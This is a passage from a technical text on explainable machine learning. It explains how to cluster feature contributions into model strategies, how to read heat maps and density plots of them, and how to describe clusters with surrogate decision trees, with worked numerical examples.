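Global Attribution Mapping, which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, compares which features matter most rather than the raw sizes of their contributions:

1. Take the absolute value of each contribution and divide it by the case's total, so that every case has shares adding up to one.
2. Rank the features of each case by their shares.
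3. Measure how much the rankings of two cases differ, giving more weight to the features with large shares.
4. Choose k real cases, called medoids, that minimise the total distance from every case to its nearest medoid.

The result is k typical explanations, each with the proportion of cases it represents. These explanations are medoids, so each belongs to an actual case that an analyst can look up, whereas the average of a group may not resemble any of its members.

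One of the distances they propose multiplies each squared difference in rank by the feature's shares in both cases. For the case 1,1,1, the shares of a, b and s are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This case is about 0.04 from the neighbour with the same rule and 0.375 from the neighbour with the other rule, so the two neighbours are no longer tied. The drawback, as with any use of absolute values, is that cases with opposite outputs can coincide.

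Ibrahim and colleagues found that the method recovered the known feature importances of simulated data and agreed with the weights of interpretable models on real data. Practitioners in their user studies also found the explanations intuitive, which is useful for communication, although people can find a wrong grouping intuitive too.

### SUBPLEX: removing noise before clustering

When a model has hundreds or thousands of features, many small, irrelevant contributions can also combine to hide the few that distinguish the groups. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies PCA to the contribution vectors before running k-means. It shows the resulting groups on a map, next to bar charts of each feature's average contribution per group.

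Chan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial cases with two features. In half of the cases, only the first feature predicts the class, and in the other half, only the second does. A random forest reached 99.95% accuracy, and LIME produced an explanation for every case. They then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers to the explanations. Without PCA, k-means became slower and much worse at recovering the two halves, but it remained accurate with PCA.

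The test shows that PCA can remove noise, but it is an easy test. The two halves cover different ranges of both features, so an analyst could have separated them from the input values alone. They are also the same size, so the test doesn't show whether PCA would preserve a rare strategy. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and a rare strategy adds little variance. If a feature's contribution is 1 for 1% of cases and 0 for the rest, its variance is about 0.01, the same as for an ordinary feature whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the vectors to a few components could therefore remove a rare strategy along with the noise.

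Chan and colleagues also tried the system on a neural network trained on 6,600 credit applications with 37 features. An expert first removed a group in which no feature contributed much, then identified five groups that depended on different features, such as recent credit enquiries, the age of accounts or past late payments.

Another of their experiments suggests that discarding the group without large contributions is risky. They added meaningless random features to the data and retrained the network. It made little use of these features for the groups with a clear pattern, but seemed to rely on them more for the groups without one. An analyst looking for flaws in a model should probably examine the cases that are hard to explain rather than delete them.

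Five data scientists explored the system in one-hour interviews. They compared groups, noticed features with surprisingly large contributions, and raised possible problems such as overfitting and leaked data. But most distrusted the layout of the map, and some asked where its axes were. The participants also agreed that checking every feature of every group was tedious. The interviews show that the tool can help people form hypotheses, but without a quantitative study, it is unknown how often those hypotheses were right.

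The data scientists had good reason to be sceptical, because some of the separation on the map comes from the clustering. To emphasise the groups, the system shrinks distances within each group by 30% when it places a set of guiding points, and increases those points' influence on cases in the same group. The map is therefore not independent evidence for the groups.

### Melody: grouping cases and features together

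A group of cases is easier to understand if the features that matter to it also form a group. Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, look for both kinds of group at once. They put the contributions into a table with one row per case and one column per feature, make all entries non-negative, and scale them so that they add up to one. In this example from the paper, it is natural to group the first two cases and features, and the last two:

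| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Case 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The summary keeps only the total of each block, here 0.4 and 0.6, and the totals of the rows and columns. The program reconstructs the table by spreading each block's total in proportion to the row and column totals. This reproduces the upper block exactly. In the lower block, it gives 0.133 and 0.267 for case 3, and 0.067 and 0.133 for case 4.

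The information loss compares each original entry p with its reconstruction q:

Σ p · log(p / q)

The loss is 0.105 for the two-by-two grouping, 0.778 if everything forms one group, and zero if nothing is merged. To avoid merging nothing, Melody minimises the loss plus a penalty for every group of cases and every group of features. With this simple measure of loss and equal penalties, the two-by-two grouping has the lowest total if the penalty per group is between about 0.05 and 0.34. Melody itself computes the loss separately for each group, so that a few large contributions do not dominate.

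The search starts with every case and feature in its own group. It repeatedly picks a group at random and merges it with the best partner if that lowers the total cost. Comparing all possible partners is slow, so the program uses hashing, which quickly finds groups with similar contributions. The running times on a laptop were:

| Data | Cases × features | All partners | With hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
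| Credit applications | 10,459 × 167 | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Bird photographs | 11,788 × 1,330 | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Customer complaints | 22,200 × 500 | over 7 hours | 9 seconds |

Chan and colleagues also capped extreme contributions and started the search from a rough preliminary grouping. Together with the separate loss for each group, these changes reduced the information loss by 78% to 99% compared with a plain version of the method. The summary therefore describes the contributions more accurately, but its groups may not be distinct strategies, because Melody must also divide a continuous range into groups if that improves the summary's score.

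The bird photographs produced 37 groups of cases and 49 groups of features, and the complaints produced 28 groups of cases and 23 of features. Chan and colleagues show how an analyst could explore these groups but leave a user study for future work. Such a study would be valuable because dozens of groups may be too many for a person to take in, even if they are an efficient summary for a computer.

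### Choosing groups by program or by eye

An analyst can draw a line around a group of dots on the map instead of relying on a program to find the groups. ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to software for viewing SpRAy results, recommends this for the horse classifier of Lapuschkin and colleagues. K-means revealed little, but several small groups stood out on the t-SNE map. The images in one tear-shaped group all had copyright notices at the bottom, and the relevance maps confirmed that the classifier was using them. Other small groups had their own notices.

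People are good at noticing irregular shapes and small islands, which k-means tends to miss because it is biased toward compact groups of similar size. They can also look at the images immediately and drop a group that makes no sense. However, they see only a two-dimensional projection, including any gaps it created, and two analysts may draw different group boundaries.

A program that groups the full vectors avoids the map's distortions, and others can repeat the procedure. But its results depend on less visible choices, such as the distance measure and the number of groups. It can also be harder to notice when the program has split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups.

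A good compromise is to colour the map by the groups a program found in the full vectors. If an island has one colour, the two methods agree. In SpRAy, however, the groups and the t-SNE map can share the same neighbour links and are then not independent. If an island has no colour of its own, the analyst can check whether its members are also close together in the full vectors. In either case, agreement is evidence only that the cases have similar contributions, not that the model applies a common rule to them.

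### How many groups?

In all these methods, the number of strategies depends partly on a choice by the analyst. The analyst decides which jump in the eigenvalues to use in SpRAy, where to stop in hierarchical clustering, and what value of k to use in Global Attribution Mapping. Melody finds the number automatically, but the result depends on the penalty the user sets for each group.

Two analyses of credit data that FICO, a credit-scoring company, released for a competition show how much the findings can vary. The expert who used SUBPLEX found five patterns. The analyst in the Melody example concluded that the model mainly used past late payments and then an external estimate of risk, which together covered more than 70% of the applicants. The analyses also used different networks and explanation methods, so clustering is not the only reason the findings differ, but neither finding should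 be presented as a fact about lending.

Testing the groups by checking whether their average contributions differ is almost worthless, because the program formed the groups to be different. Suppose the contributions of one feature for 1,000 cases follow a single bell curve, and k-means cuts it in half. The two averages then differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test gives a t-value of about 42, far above the usual threshold of 2. New cases would show the same difference, since the program assigns each of them to the nearer centre.

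Checking for a gap between the groups is more informative. The analyst can draw a line through the two groups' averages in the full space and count how many cases fall near the midpoint between them. The midpoint is nearly empty if the groups are well separated, but it is the most crowded place if the cases form a single bell curve. When there are many features, the analyst should use half of the cases to find the line and count only the other half, because a program can find accidental gaps in the data it was fitted to.

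If many cases lie near the midpoint between groups, the groups can still be useful as sections of a continuous range, like age bands. But the analyst should avoid claiming that the model switches strategies at the boundary.

### Do the groups come back?

A real group should not depend on a few particular cases. The analyst can test this by drawing several random subsets, clustering each one, and comparing how two subsets group the cases they share. The usual measure is the Rand index, the proportion of pairs of cases that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. Chan and colleagues used the Rand index to measure how well SUBPLEX recovered the known halves of their artificial data.

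The Rand index can be high by chance. If two groupings each put a random 5% of cases into a small group and the rest into a large one, they agree on about 83% of pairs by chance. An adjusted version corrects for this, but both versions change little when small groups change. Suppose two runs on 1,000 cases differ only in that one separates a strategy of 10 cases and the other loses it by merging those cases with a group of 490. The runs disagree on only 4,900 of 499,500 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.99.

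It is therefore better to measure each group separately. The score for a group in one run is the number of cases it shares with its best match in the other run, divided by the number of cases in at least one of the two groups. In the example, the rare strategy scores 10/500, or 0.02, which makes the loss obvious.

A convincing group must be stable, but stability is not enough. A program that always cuts an elongated cloud of points across its longest direction may produce nearly the same two halves every time, even if no gap separates them. The analyst should also vary the number of groups and the distance measure, since repeated runs with the same settings keep the same biases.

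Retraining the model tests whether another model trained in the same way would learn the same strategy. If the retrained model relies on the other of two nearly identical columns, the contributions move to that column, but the distances between cases, and therefore the groups, can stay much the same. It is therefore best to compare which cases are grouped together before comparing which features their predictions depend on.

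A group that disappears after retraining may still have been a real strategy of the original model, so an auditor who has to approve that model cannot ignore it. But a researcher who wants to use the groups to learn about patients or customers should be much more cautious, because the strategy may reflect an accident of training rather than a pattern in the data.

### Strategies too rare to form a group

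The tests so far favour large groups, but the strategies an analyst is most likely to have missed are rare. With k-means, a rare group has to be far from the other cases to get its own centre. Suppose 990 cases form a bell-shaped cloud, 10 others lie together outside it, and the analyst asks for two groups. The 10 cases must be about eight standard deviations from the cloud's centre before separating them lowers the total squared distance more than cutting the cloud in half. Asking for more groups helps, but the program may use the extra centres to divide the cloud further.

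SpRAy is better suited to small groups because it depends on links between cases rather than total variance. However, if each case links to k neighbours, a group needs at least k + 1 members to have no links to other cases. With k = log(n), that is only about 8 members among 1,000 cases and 13 among 100,000. A smaller group is harder to find because its members have to link to cases outside it, although it may still be only weakly connected to them.

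Resampling makes the problem worse. If the model uses a strategy on only ten of 1,000 cases, a random half of the cases will include about five of those ten, too few for SpRAy to isolate completely. The group can therefore fail the stability test even though the model does treat those cases differently. For small groups, it makes more sense to keep all the members and resample only the other cases, or to collect or construct more examples of the same kind and see whether they join the group.

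criticaldata's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, the documentation of another implementation, warns that the method becomes unstable with very few samples. It nevertheless recommends inspecting small groups if nearly all their members have the same label and the model concentrates on a small part of the image. This is sound advice, since looking at ten images takes little time and missing a serious flaw can be costly. Strategies that apply to only one or two cases are beyond the reach of clustering altogether, and the analyst has to look for them as outliers.

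### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three free programs that together carry out the whole analysis. Zennit computes the relevance maps, CoRelAy groups and projects them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. *PLOS ONE* published the journal version in January 2026 (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026).

A CoRelAy analysis is a series of interchangeable steps, and the program stores intermediate results so the user can change one setting without starting again. The example in the paper computes eight eigenvalues, runs k-means with every number of groups from 2 to 19, and makes a t-SNE map. The k-means runs make it easy to see how the grouping changes with the number of groups. ViRelAy then lets the user select dots on the map and view the corresponding images, relevance maps and groups side by side.

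Both programs have reached version 1.0.0 and support Python 3.11 to 3.13, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of corelay* and *Recent Releases of virelay*. The new version of CoRelAy introduced some incompatible changes, so there is a guide for adapting older analyses. CoRelAy can process any kind of data, but ViRelAy currently supports only images, so an insurer with a table of applicants would need another program to display the results.

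The CoRelAy release also corrected an error in one of its formulas for similarity, which had used the distance d instead of its square:

K(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

For two cases at a distance of 3 with σ = 1, the old version gave a similarity of 0.223 instead of 0.011, about twenty times too high. Analyses that only link nearest neighbours, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, do not use this formula, but anyone who chose it in an older version should repeat the clustering. The new version also starts its t-SNE maps from random positions, so they can differ between runs.

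## Reading the map with heat maps and density plots

After a program or an analyst finds a group of cases with similar contributions, someone still has to work out what those cases have in common and how the model treats them. Collaris and van Wijk built StrategyAtlas for this purpose, and it links the strategy map to plots of the features' values and contributions.

### The StrategyAtlas workflow

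An analyst can work through the views in this order:

1. Compare the data map with the strategy map. Each case appears on both, so colouring a group on one map shows where its members lie on the other.
2. Colour the strategy map by a single feature to get a heat map.
3. Select a cluster and compare it with the other cases in a list of density plots, which covers many features at once.
4. Summarise the cluster with a small decision tree.

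The heat maps and density plots complement each other. Each heat map shows one feature's values or contributions for all cases, so a model with 50 features needs 100 heat maps to cover them all. The density plots cover all the features together but don't show where each case lies on the map. Collaris and colleagues call the individual plots simple and credit the insights to the interactive workflow as a whole. StrategyAtlas also offers several ways to use the strategies to simplify or improve the model.

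### Colouring the map by one feature

A heat map usually gives positive contributions one colour, negative contributions another, and contributions near zero a neutral shade. SHAP's own plots use red for positive and blue for negative. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that this reverses a common convention. In a strategy map from TU/e, red and blue instead stand for two groups of people, so the legend is worth checking.

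A sharp edge between two colours means that the feature's contribution jumps from one area of the map to the next. A gap between two islands is more likely to be real if it coincides with such an edge. If every feature has matching colours on both sides of the gap, the projection may have split a continuous range. But a contribution can jump even when the model applies the same rule on both sides. In the earlier example of customers aged 20 or 80, age would produce a sharp edge although the model is linear.

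A smooth gradient means that the contribution changes gradually, so any boundary within that area would be arbitrary. Gradients are common because the projection places cases by their contributions, so a feature's contributions tend to vary smoothly across the map when they are large. A heat map of the feature's values is often more informative because the projection doesn't use those values directly. If the values still form a pattern, either the feature or something correlated with it affects how the model treats the cases.

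Speckle, a mix of differently coloured dots, usually means that the feature had little effect on the layout. Its contributions may be small, or they may be noisy because LIME or KernelSHAP used too few synthetic cases. The analyst can recompute some contributions with more synthetic cases to see whether the speckle fades.

Speckle can also appear in the values of a feature that matters a great deal. Take the model that outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0, and let a and b vary evenly between 0 and 1. These two cases follow different rules:

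| s | a | b | Output | φ_s | φ_a | φ_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |

Their contribution vectors are identical, so no map of contributions can separate them. A heat map of s would show both colours in the same place, even though s determines which rule applies.

The colour scale also affects how features compare across heat maps. If every heat map has its own scale, a feature whose contributions range from −0.01 to 0.01 looks as vivid as one whose contributions range from −1 to 1. With a shared scale, the first would be almost uniformly neutral. But extreme cases can stretch a shared scale. If one contribution is 50 and all the others lie between −1 and 1, a scale from −50 to 50 leaves only 2% of its range for the others. The analyst can cut the scale off at, say, the 1st and 99th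 percentiles, but should then look at the extreme cases separately, because the model may use a rare strategy for them.

### Comparing a cluster with the other cases

The density plot list compares how each feature's values and contributions are distributed in the selected cluster and in the remaining cases. An insurance analyst might find, for example, that customers in a cluster have the same range of ages as everyone else but that age contributes far more to their predictions.

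*A Visual Analytics System for Multi-model Comparison on Clinical Data Predictions* (2020) describes a similar view for hospital admissions, a table with a row for each feature and a column for each selected cluster. Each cell contains two histograms of the feature's contributions, one for the cluster and one for the other admissions. If a feature's contributions tend to be higher in the cluster, the model relies heavily on that feature there.

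Several columns help because "the other cases" may be a mixture of strategies. Suppose three clusters are the same size, and a feature contributes about −1 in the first, 0 in the second and +1 in the third. The second cluster then has about the same average contribution as the rest, although its contributions differ from those in both of the other clusters. The analyst would notice this from the curve for the rest, which has two peaks with a dip where the second cluster lies.

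Contributions also need a common horizontal axis, because on separate axes a narrow spread around zero could look as wide as a large effect. *IMACS* (2022), a method for comparing image classifiers, uses one axis for all its histograms of contributions. In its example, one of two models has learned to associate a watermark with sunflowers. The watermark's contributions lie far to the right for that model and near zero for the other. Feature values such as age and income cannot share an axis because they have different units.

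### How smoothing can hide or invent a peak

A density curve is a smoothed histogram. To draw one, the program places a small bell curve over each observed number and averages them:

p(x) = (1 / nh) Σ_i K((x − x_i) / h)

Here x₁, …, x_n are the observed values or contributions, K is the standard bell curve, and the bandwidth h is the width of each small curve. The area under the full curve is one for any number of cases, so the curve for a cluster of 10 cases can be as tall as the curve for the other 990. The analyst therefore needs to see the counts too.

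The bandwidth determines how many peaks appear. Two observations with a distance of D between them produce two peaks only if h is less than D/2. For two equally large bell-shaped groups with a standard deviation of σ, the condition is

D > 2√(σ² + h²)

Suppose a feature's contributions to 1,000 predictions form two such groups, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both peaks are visible if h is below 0.87. A common rule sets h to 1.06 times the overall standard deviation divided by n^(1/5), which gives 0.30, so the plot shows both groups.

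If 10 of the 1,000 cases are given a contribution of 50, the overall standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 5.1, the bandwidth rises from 0.30 to 1.36, and the two peaks merge into one, even though the two groups still contain 99% of the data. This is a realistic risk, since Lundberg and colleagues found measurements with very large effects on just a few people. Some versions of the rule are safer for contributions because they use a measure of spread that is largely unaffected by extreme values.

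Too small a bandwidth instead creates false peaks. If a cluster has ten cases whose contributions are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a bandwidth of 0.05 produces ten peaks. An analyst who sees several peaks in a small cluster should plot the individual cases under the curve before trying to explain them.

A subtler error arises if the program chooses the bandwidth separately for each curve. For example, if the contributions for 10 selected cases and for 990 others each have a standard deviation of 1, the rule gives bandwidths of 0.67 and 0.27, which makes the curve for the selected cases about 16% wider. The simplest solution is to use the same bandwidth for both curves. Smoothing can also extend a curve into impossible values, such as a negative number of insurance claims, when many observations lie at zero.

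### Four combinations of values and contributions

For any feature, the cluster's values may be distinct or ordinary compared with the rest, and so may its contributions. The combinations suggest different explanations:

| | Distinct contributions | Ordinary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinct values** | The feature's own effect may be enough to explain the difference | The model may ignore the feature, or use it only to change the effect of others |
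| **Ordinary values** | The feature interacts with another feature | The feature does not help to tell the cluster apart |

When both are distinct, there may be nothing special about the model's treatment of the cluster, as with the 80-year-old customers.

Ordinary values with distinct contributions are the most revealing combination. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions,

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

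then the marginal Shapley value of feature j is g_j(x_j) minus the average of g_j. It depends on that feature alone, so two groups with the same distribution of values must also have the same distribution of contributions. If their contributions differ, the model cannot be such a sum, and feature j must interact with at least one other feature.

The conclusion holds strictly only for exact marginal Shapley values. Correlations can make conditional values depend on other features too, and estimates contain noise. The two distributions of values must also be the same, not just look similar after heavy smoothing.

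Such groups occur in practice. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) reports that clustering several datasets by feature values gave no useful results, while clustering them by feature contributions found a few large groups in each class.

The model with the switch s shows how to use the combinations together. Suppose the analyst has selected all cases with s = 1. The features are independent and a and b vary evenly between 0 and 1, so the formulas from the eight-case example give these distributions:

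| Feature | Values when s = 1 | Values when s = 0 | Spread of contributions, s = 1 | Spread of contributions, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | always 1 | always 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The spread is the standard deviation. The average contribution is zero in every cell, so a bar chart of averages would show no difference. In the density plots, the curve for a is three times as wide inside the cluster as outside it, and the reverse holds for b. Both features have ordinary values but distinct contributions, so both must interact with another feature. The obvious candidate is s, the only feature with distinct values.

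The row for s, however, could mislead an analyst into thinking that the model ignores s, because the contributions of s have exactly the same distribution in both groups. Running the model with a and b changed one at a time reveals the switch.

### Contribution-Value plots

The density plots show values and contributions separately, so readers cannot tell which value goes with which contribution. A Contribution-Value plot shows how a feature's contribution changes with its value. Collaris and colleagues describe it as a view between local and global explanations, since it covers the whole dataset but only one feature at a time.

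For the model with the switch, plotting the contribution of a against its value gives two straight lines that cross at a = 0.5. The line for s = 1 has a slope of ¾ and the line for s = 0 a slope of ¼. A case with a = 0.9 therefore has a contribution of either 0.3 or 0.1, and this vertical difference is a sign of interaction. The plot for s has a column of dots at s = 0 and another at s = 1, both ranging from −0.25 to 0.25. Although the columns look the same, the spread within each one shows that the effect of s depends on other features. Colouring the dots by a would show that cases with high a tend to be near the top of one column and near the bottom of the other.

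The vertical spread has other possible causes, including sampling noise, so it helps to check how a contribution changes when the feature changes slightly. TU/e describes this kind of check in ExplainExplore, the tool Collaris developed for single predictions. In its example, a model predicts a 28% risk of diabetes for one person, and skin thickness is among the most important features. If a slight increase in skin thickness made that feature almost irrelevant, the analyst would have reason to doubt the explanation.

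In an online survey of 22 machine learning professionals and visualisation experts, Collaris and van Wijk found that participants gave more correct answers, felt more confident and reached insights faster with Contribution-Value plots than with earlier plots. The greater confidence is encouraging because accuracy also improved. But the survey was small, the plot's designers ran it, and it did not test whether people could interpret a cluster on a strategy map.

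### Do people read contributions correctly?

The survey also suggested that small differences in how contributions are computed can lead people to interpret them very differently. Collaris and van Wijk therefore worked with three colleagues to study data scientists' mental models, meaning what they assume a contribution represents. Their study identified several properties that a contribution method can have, three of which are particularly relevant to plots. Additivity and proportionality amount to the sum rule, which SHAP satisfies but LIME need not. Actionability means that a small change in an important feature will change the prediction, which holds for LIME's slopes but not always for SHAP.

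The last property is the easiest to get wrong on a strategy map. Density plots that show large positive SHAP contributions from the number of past claims throughout a cluster do not justify telling those customers that one claim fewer would have lowered their predicted risk. Only running the model with fewer claims can test that.

The 2026 experiments by Collaris and colleagues give a better idea of how often people make mistakes. They showed 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree explanations of two house-price predictions. The explanations came in three forms:

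- a bar chart, with one bar per feature
- a waterfall plot, which joins the bars into a path from the average prediction to the actual one
- a force plot, which packs the positive and negative contributions on either side of the prediction

Each participant used two of these and answered nine questions about each. The coefficients of the statistical model that the researchers fitted to the answers imply these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

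| Question about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether a feature raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| The combined effect of features | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot was not significantly better than the bar chart, and the force plot was worse overall, although the researchers had expected the more elaborate plots to do better. More strikingly, everyone struggled with the last two kinds of question. Scores were especially low on two individual questions, whose content may explain part of the difficulty. Even so, people who can tell which features matter most may misunderstand the direction of an effect, and a density plot of contributions requires them to understand that direction for hundreds of cases at once.

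The researchers then suspected the plots' design, so they redrew the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where people usually expect them. These changes brought no notable improvement among 279 new participants. Across both studies, people who said they knew more about AI found the plots more informative but scored slightly worse. These people were not necessarily professional data scientists, so the result may not apply to StrategyAtlas's intended users, but it is a reason not to assume that experts will read the plots correctly. Chromik likewise writes in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine learning experts struggle to interpret Shapley plots appropriately.

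Practice seems to help. In the first experiment, participants generally did better with the second plot they saw, and the force plot's disadvantage largely disappeared among people who had already used another plot. An insurer could let its analysts practise on a model with known strategies, such as the one with the switch, before interpreting a real one.

Bove (2023) found in laboratory studies that adding contextual information to an interface for feature contributions made the contributions easier to understand, as did adding ways to explore the explanations. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, reported early results in favour of showing many explanations together. These results support the general approach of StrategyAtlas, although neither study tested its heat maps or density plots.

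More recent work on complete systems relies mostly on users' opinions. Lopes, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning*, built a tool that combines views of single predictions, the whole model and the training data. Six people with machine learning experience tried it on a text classifier, found it very useful and used what they learned to decide how to improve the model. Several linked views therefore need not overwhelm experienced users, but six favourable opinions don't establish how often such users reach a wrong conclusion. To measure that, researchers would have to give them a model whose strategies are already known and count how many of those strategies they describe correctly.

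Describing a cluster in words is another source of error. *VINE* (2019), which presents a method for visualising interactions, notes that SHAP's developers labelled their clusters by hand because SHAP does not produce short descriptions. Two analysts could use the same density plots and label a cluster differently, one by the feature with the most unusual values and the other by the feature with the most unusual contributions.

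## Describing a strategy with a small decision tree

A small decision tree describes a cluster by exact conditions, such as "self-employed and under 40", instead of an analyst's loose label. A program can then count how many cases meet those conditions and how many of those cases belong to the cluster.

### Three uses of a tree

An analyst can use a tree for three purposes, and the diagrams look much the same. What differs is the training data and the quantity that the tree predicts:

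| Purpose | Training cases | The tree predicts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the whole model | All | The model's prediction | What does the model do in general? |
| Imitate the model within a cluster | Those in the cluster | The model's prediction | How does the model treat these cases? |
| Describe the cluster | All | Whether a case is in the cluster | Which cases does the model treat this way? |

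*Model Transparency and Interpretability*, a survey for the insurance industry by Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022), calls an explanation of a group of similar cases "regional", halfway between local and global. Imitating the model within a cluster and describing the cluster are both regional explanations, but they give different information.

The tree in StrategyAtlas's cluster view separates the selected cases from all the others, so it shows which cases get a certain treatment but not what that treatment is. If the tree picks out self-employed applicants, the model might be rejecting them, accepting them, or basing its predictions on their savings instead of their income. To find out, the analyst has to look at the contributions or fit a second tree to the model's predictions within the cluster. Most decision trees have predictions in their leaves, so someone could misread "90%" in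 a leaf as the chance of rejection when it is the share of applicants in that leaf who belong to the cluster.

The example model outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0. A tree with a single split on s perfectly describes the cases with s = 1. A tree that imitates the model within that group also needs only one split, on a. Both trees are needed to explain the rule.

### How a tree chooses a split

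Most programs build a tree by looking for splits that make the resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity. If a proportion p of a group belongs to the cluster, its impurity is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This is the probability that two random draws from the group give one case inside the cluster and one outside. It is zero when all cases are the same kind and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

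Suppose 200 of 1,000 insurance applicants are in the cluster, so that p = 0.2 and the impurity is 0.32. The program tries splitting them by whether they are self-employed:

| Applicants | Number | In the cluster | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 250 | 180 | 0.403 |
| Not self-employed | 750 | 20 | 0.052 |

The impurity after the split is the average of the two groups' impurities, weighted by group size: 0.25 × 0.403 + 0.75 × 0.052 ≈ 0.14. The program compares this value with those of all other possible splits, keeps the split with the lowest impurity, and repeats the search within each branch.

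The description "self-employed" has a precision of 72%, because 180 of the 250 people it covers are in the cluster. Its recall is 90%, because it covers 180 of the cluster's 200 members. Fidelity, the share of all cases that the tree classifies correctly, is (180 + 730) / 1,000, or 91%. But a tree that placed nobody in the cluster would have a fidelity of 80%, or 99% if the cluster had only 10 applicants. Precision and recall are therefore more informative than fidelity, especially when the cluster is small.

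Recall can also be zero for a small cluster even when the tree has narrowed the search for its members. Suppose a leaf holds 25 of 1,000 applicants, including all 10 members of the cluster. The other 15 are the majority, so the program labels the leaf "not in the cluster" and recall is zero. The analyst should look at the proportions in the leaves as well as the labels, or give the cluster's members more weight during training.

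More splits usually make the description more precise but harder to read. Suppose 190 of the self-employed applicants have incomes that vary a lot from year to year, and 171 of them are in the cluster. Adding this condition raises precision to 90% and lowers recall slightly, to 86%, which is probably a good trade-off. But a tree with five levels of splits can have 32 leaves, and a tree that keeps splitting can become perfect on its training cases by memorising them. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model. It recommends always reporting the tree's error and using cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the tree to some of the cases and tests it on the rest.

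Choosing one split at a time can also hide a model's structure. In the model with the switch, half of the eight possible cases have output 1, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on s leaves both halves evenly mixed and the impurity unchanged, while splitting on a or b lowers it to 0.375. A program that builds a tree this way to imitate the whole model therefore starts with a or b and ends up with six leaves. A tree that starts with s would need only four and would show the two rules clearly.

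### From TREPAN to model extraction

Delcaillau and colleagues think that global surrogates were probably the first approach to interpretability. An early example from the 1990s is TREPAN, a program that Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed to imitate neural networks. Ordinary tree programs have fewer and fewer cases to work with as they move down the tree, so they often choose the lower splits badly. TREPAN can run the network on as many new cases as it needs:

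1. Label the training cases with the network's predictions.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf.
3. Generate synthetic cases that meet all the conditions on the path to this leaf, and run the network on them. Each split must be based on at least 1,000 real and synthetic cases.
4. Find the best split, which may have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
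5. Stop splitting a leaf when almost all its cases get the same prediction, and stop altogether when the tree reaches its size limit.

With a limit of 15 splits, Craven and Shavlik obtained these results on new cases:

| Data | Fidelity | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, TREPAN | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 |
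| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were much smaller than the networks' complexity might suggest, and more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's tree had ten splits, while the ordinary tree had 155. But each TREPAN split can contain several conditions, and those ten contained 36 in all.

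The formula in step 2 gives more weight to common cases. A leaf with 30% of the cases and 95% fidelity scores 0.015, while a leaf with 1% of the cases and 0% fidelity scores only 0.01. If the number of splits is limited, the program may never correct the second leaf, even if it contains an entire rare strategy.

TREPAN also draws each feature of its synthetic cases separately, so it can produce impossible combinations. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the data and draw cases from the mixture, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Their trees had higher fidelity than ordinary surrogate trees on all 12 combinations of data and model they tested. On the six medical classification tasks, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R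 is recall. Their trees scored between 0.84 and 0.997. For comparison, the description "self-employed" has an F1 score of 0.80.

One of their trees imitated a random forest that predicted diabetes. It showed that among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest gave a lower risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on prevention. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features overall, so a ranking of features would have hidden their effect. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so the tree is better evidence about the forest than about the disease.

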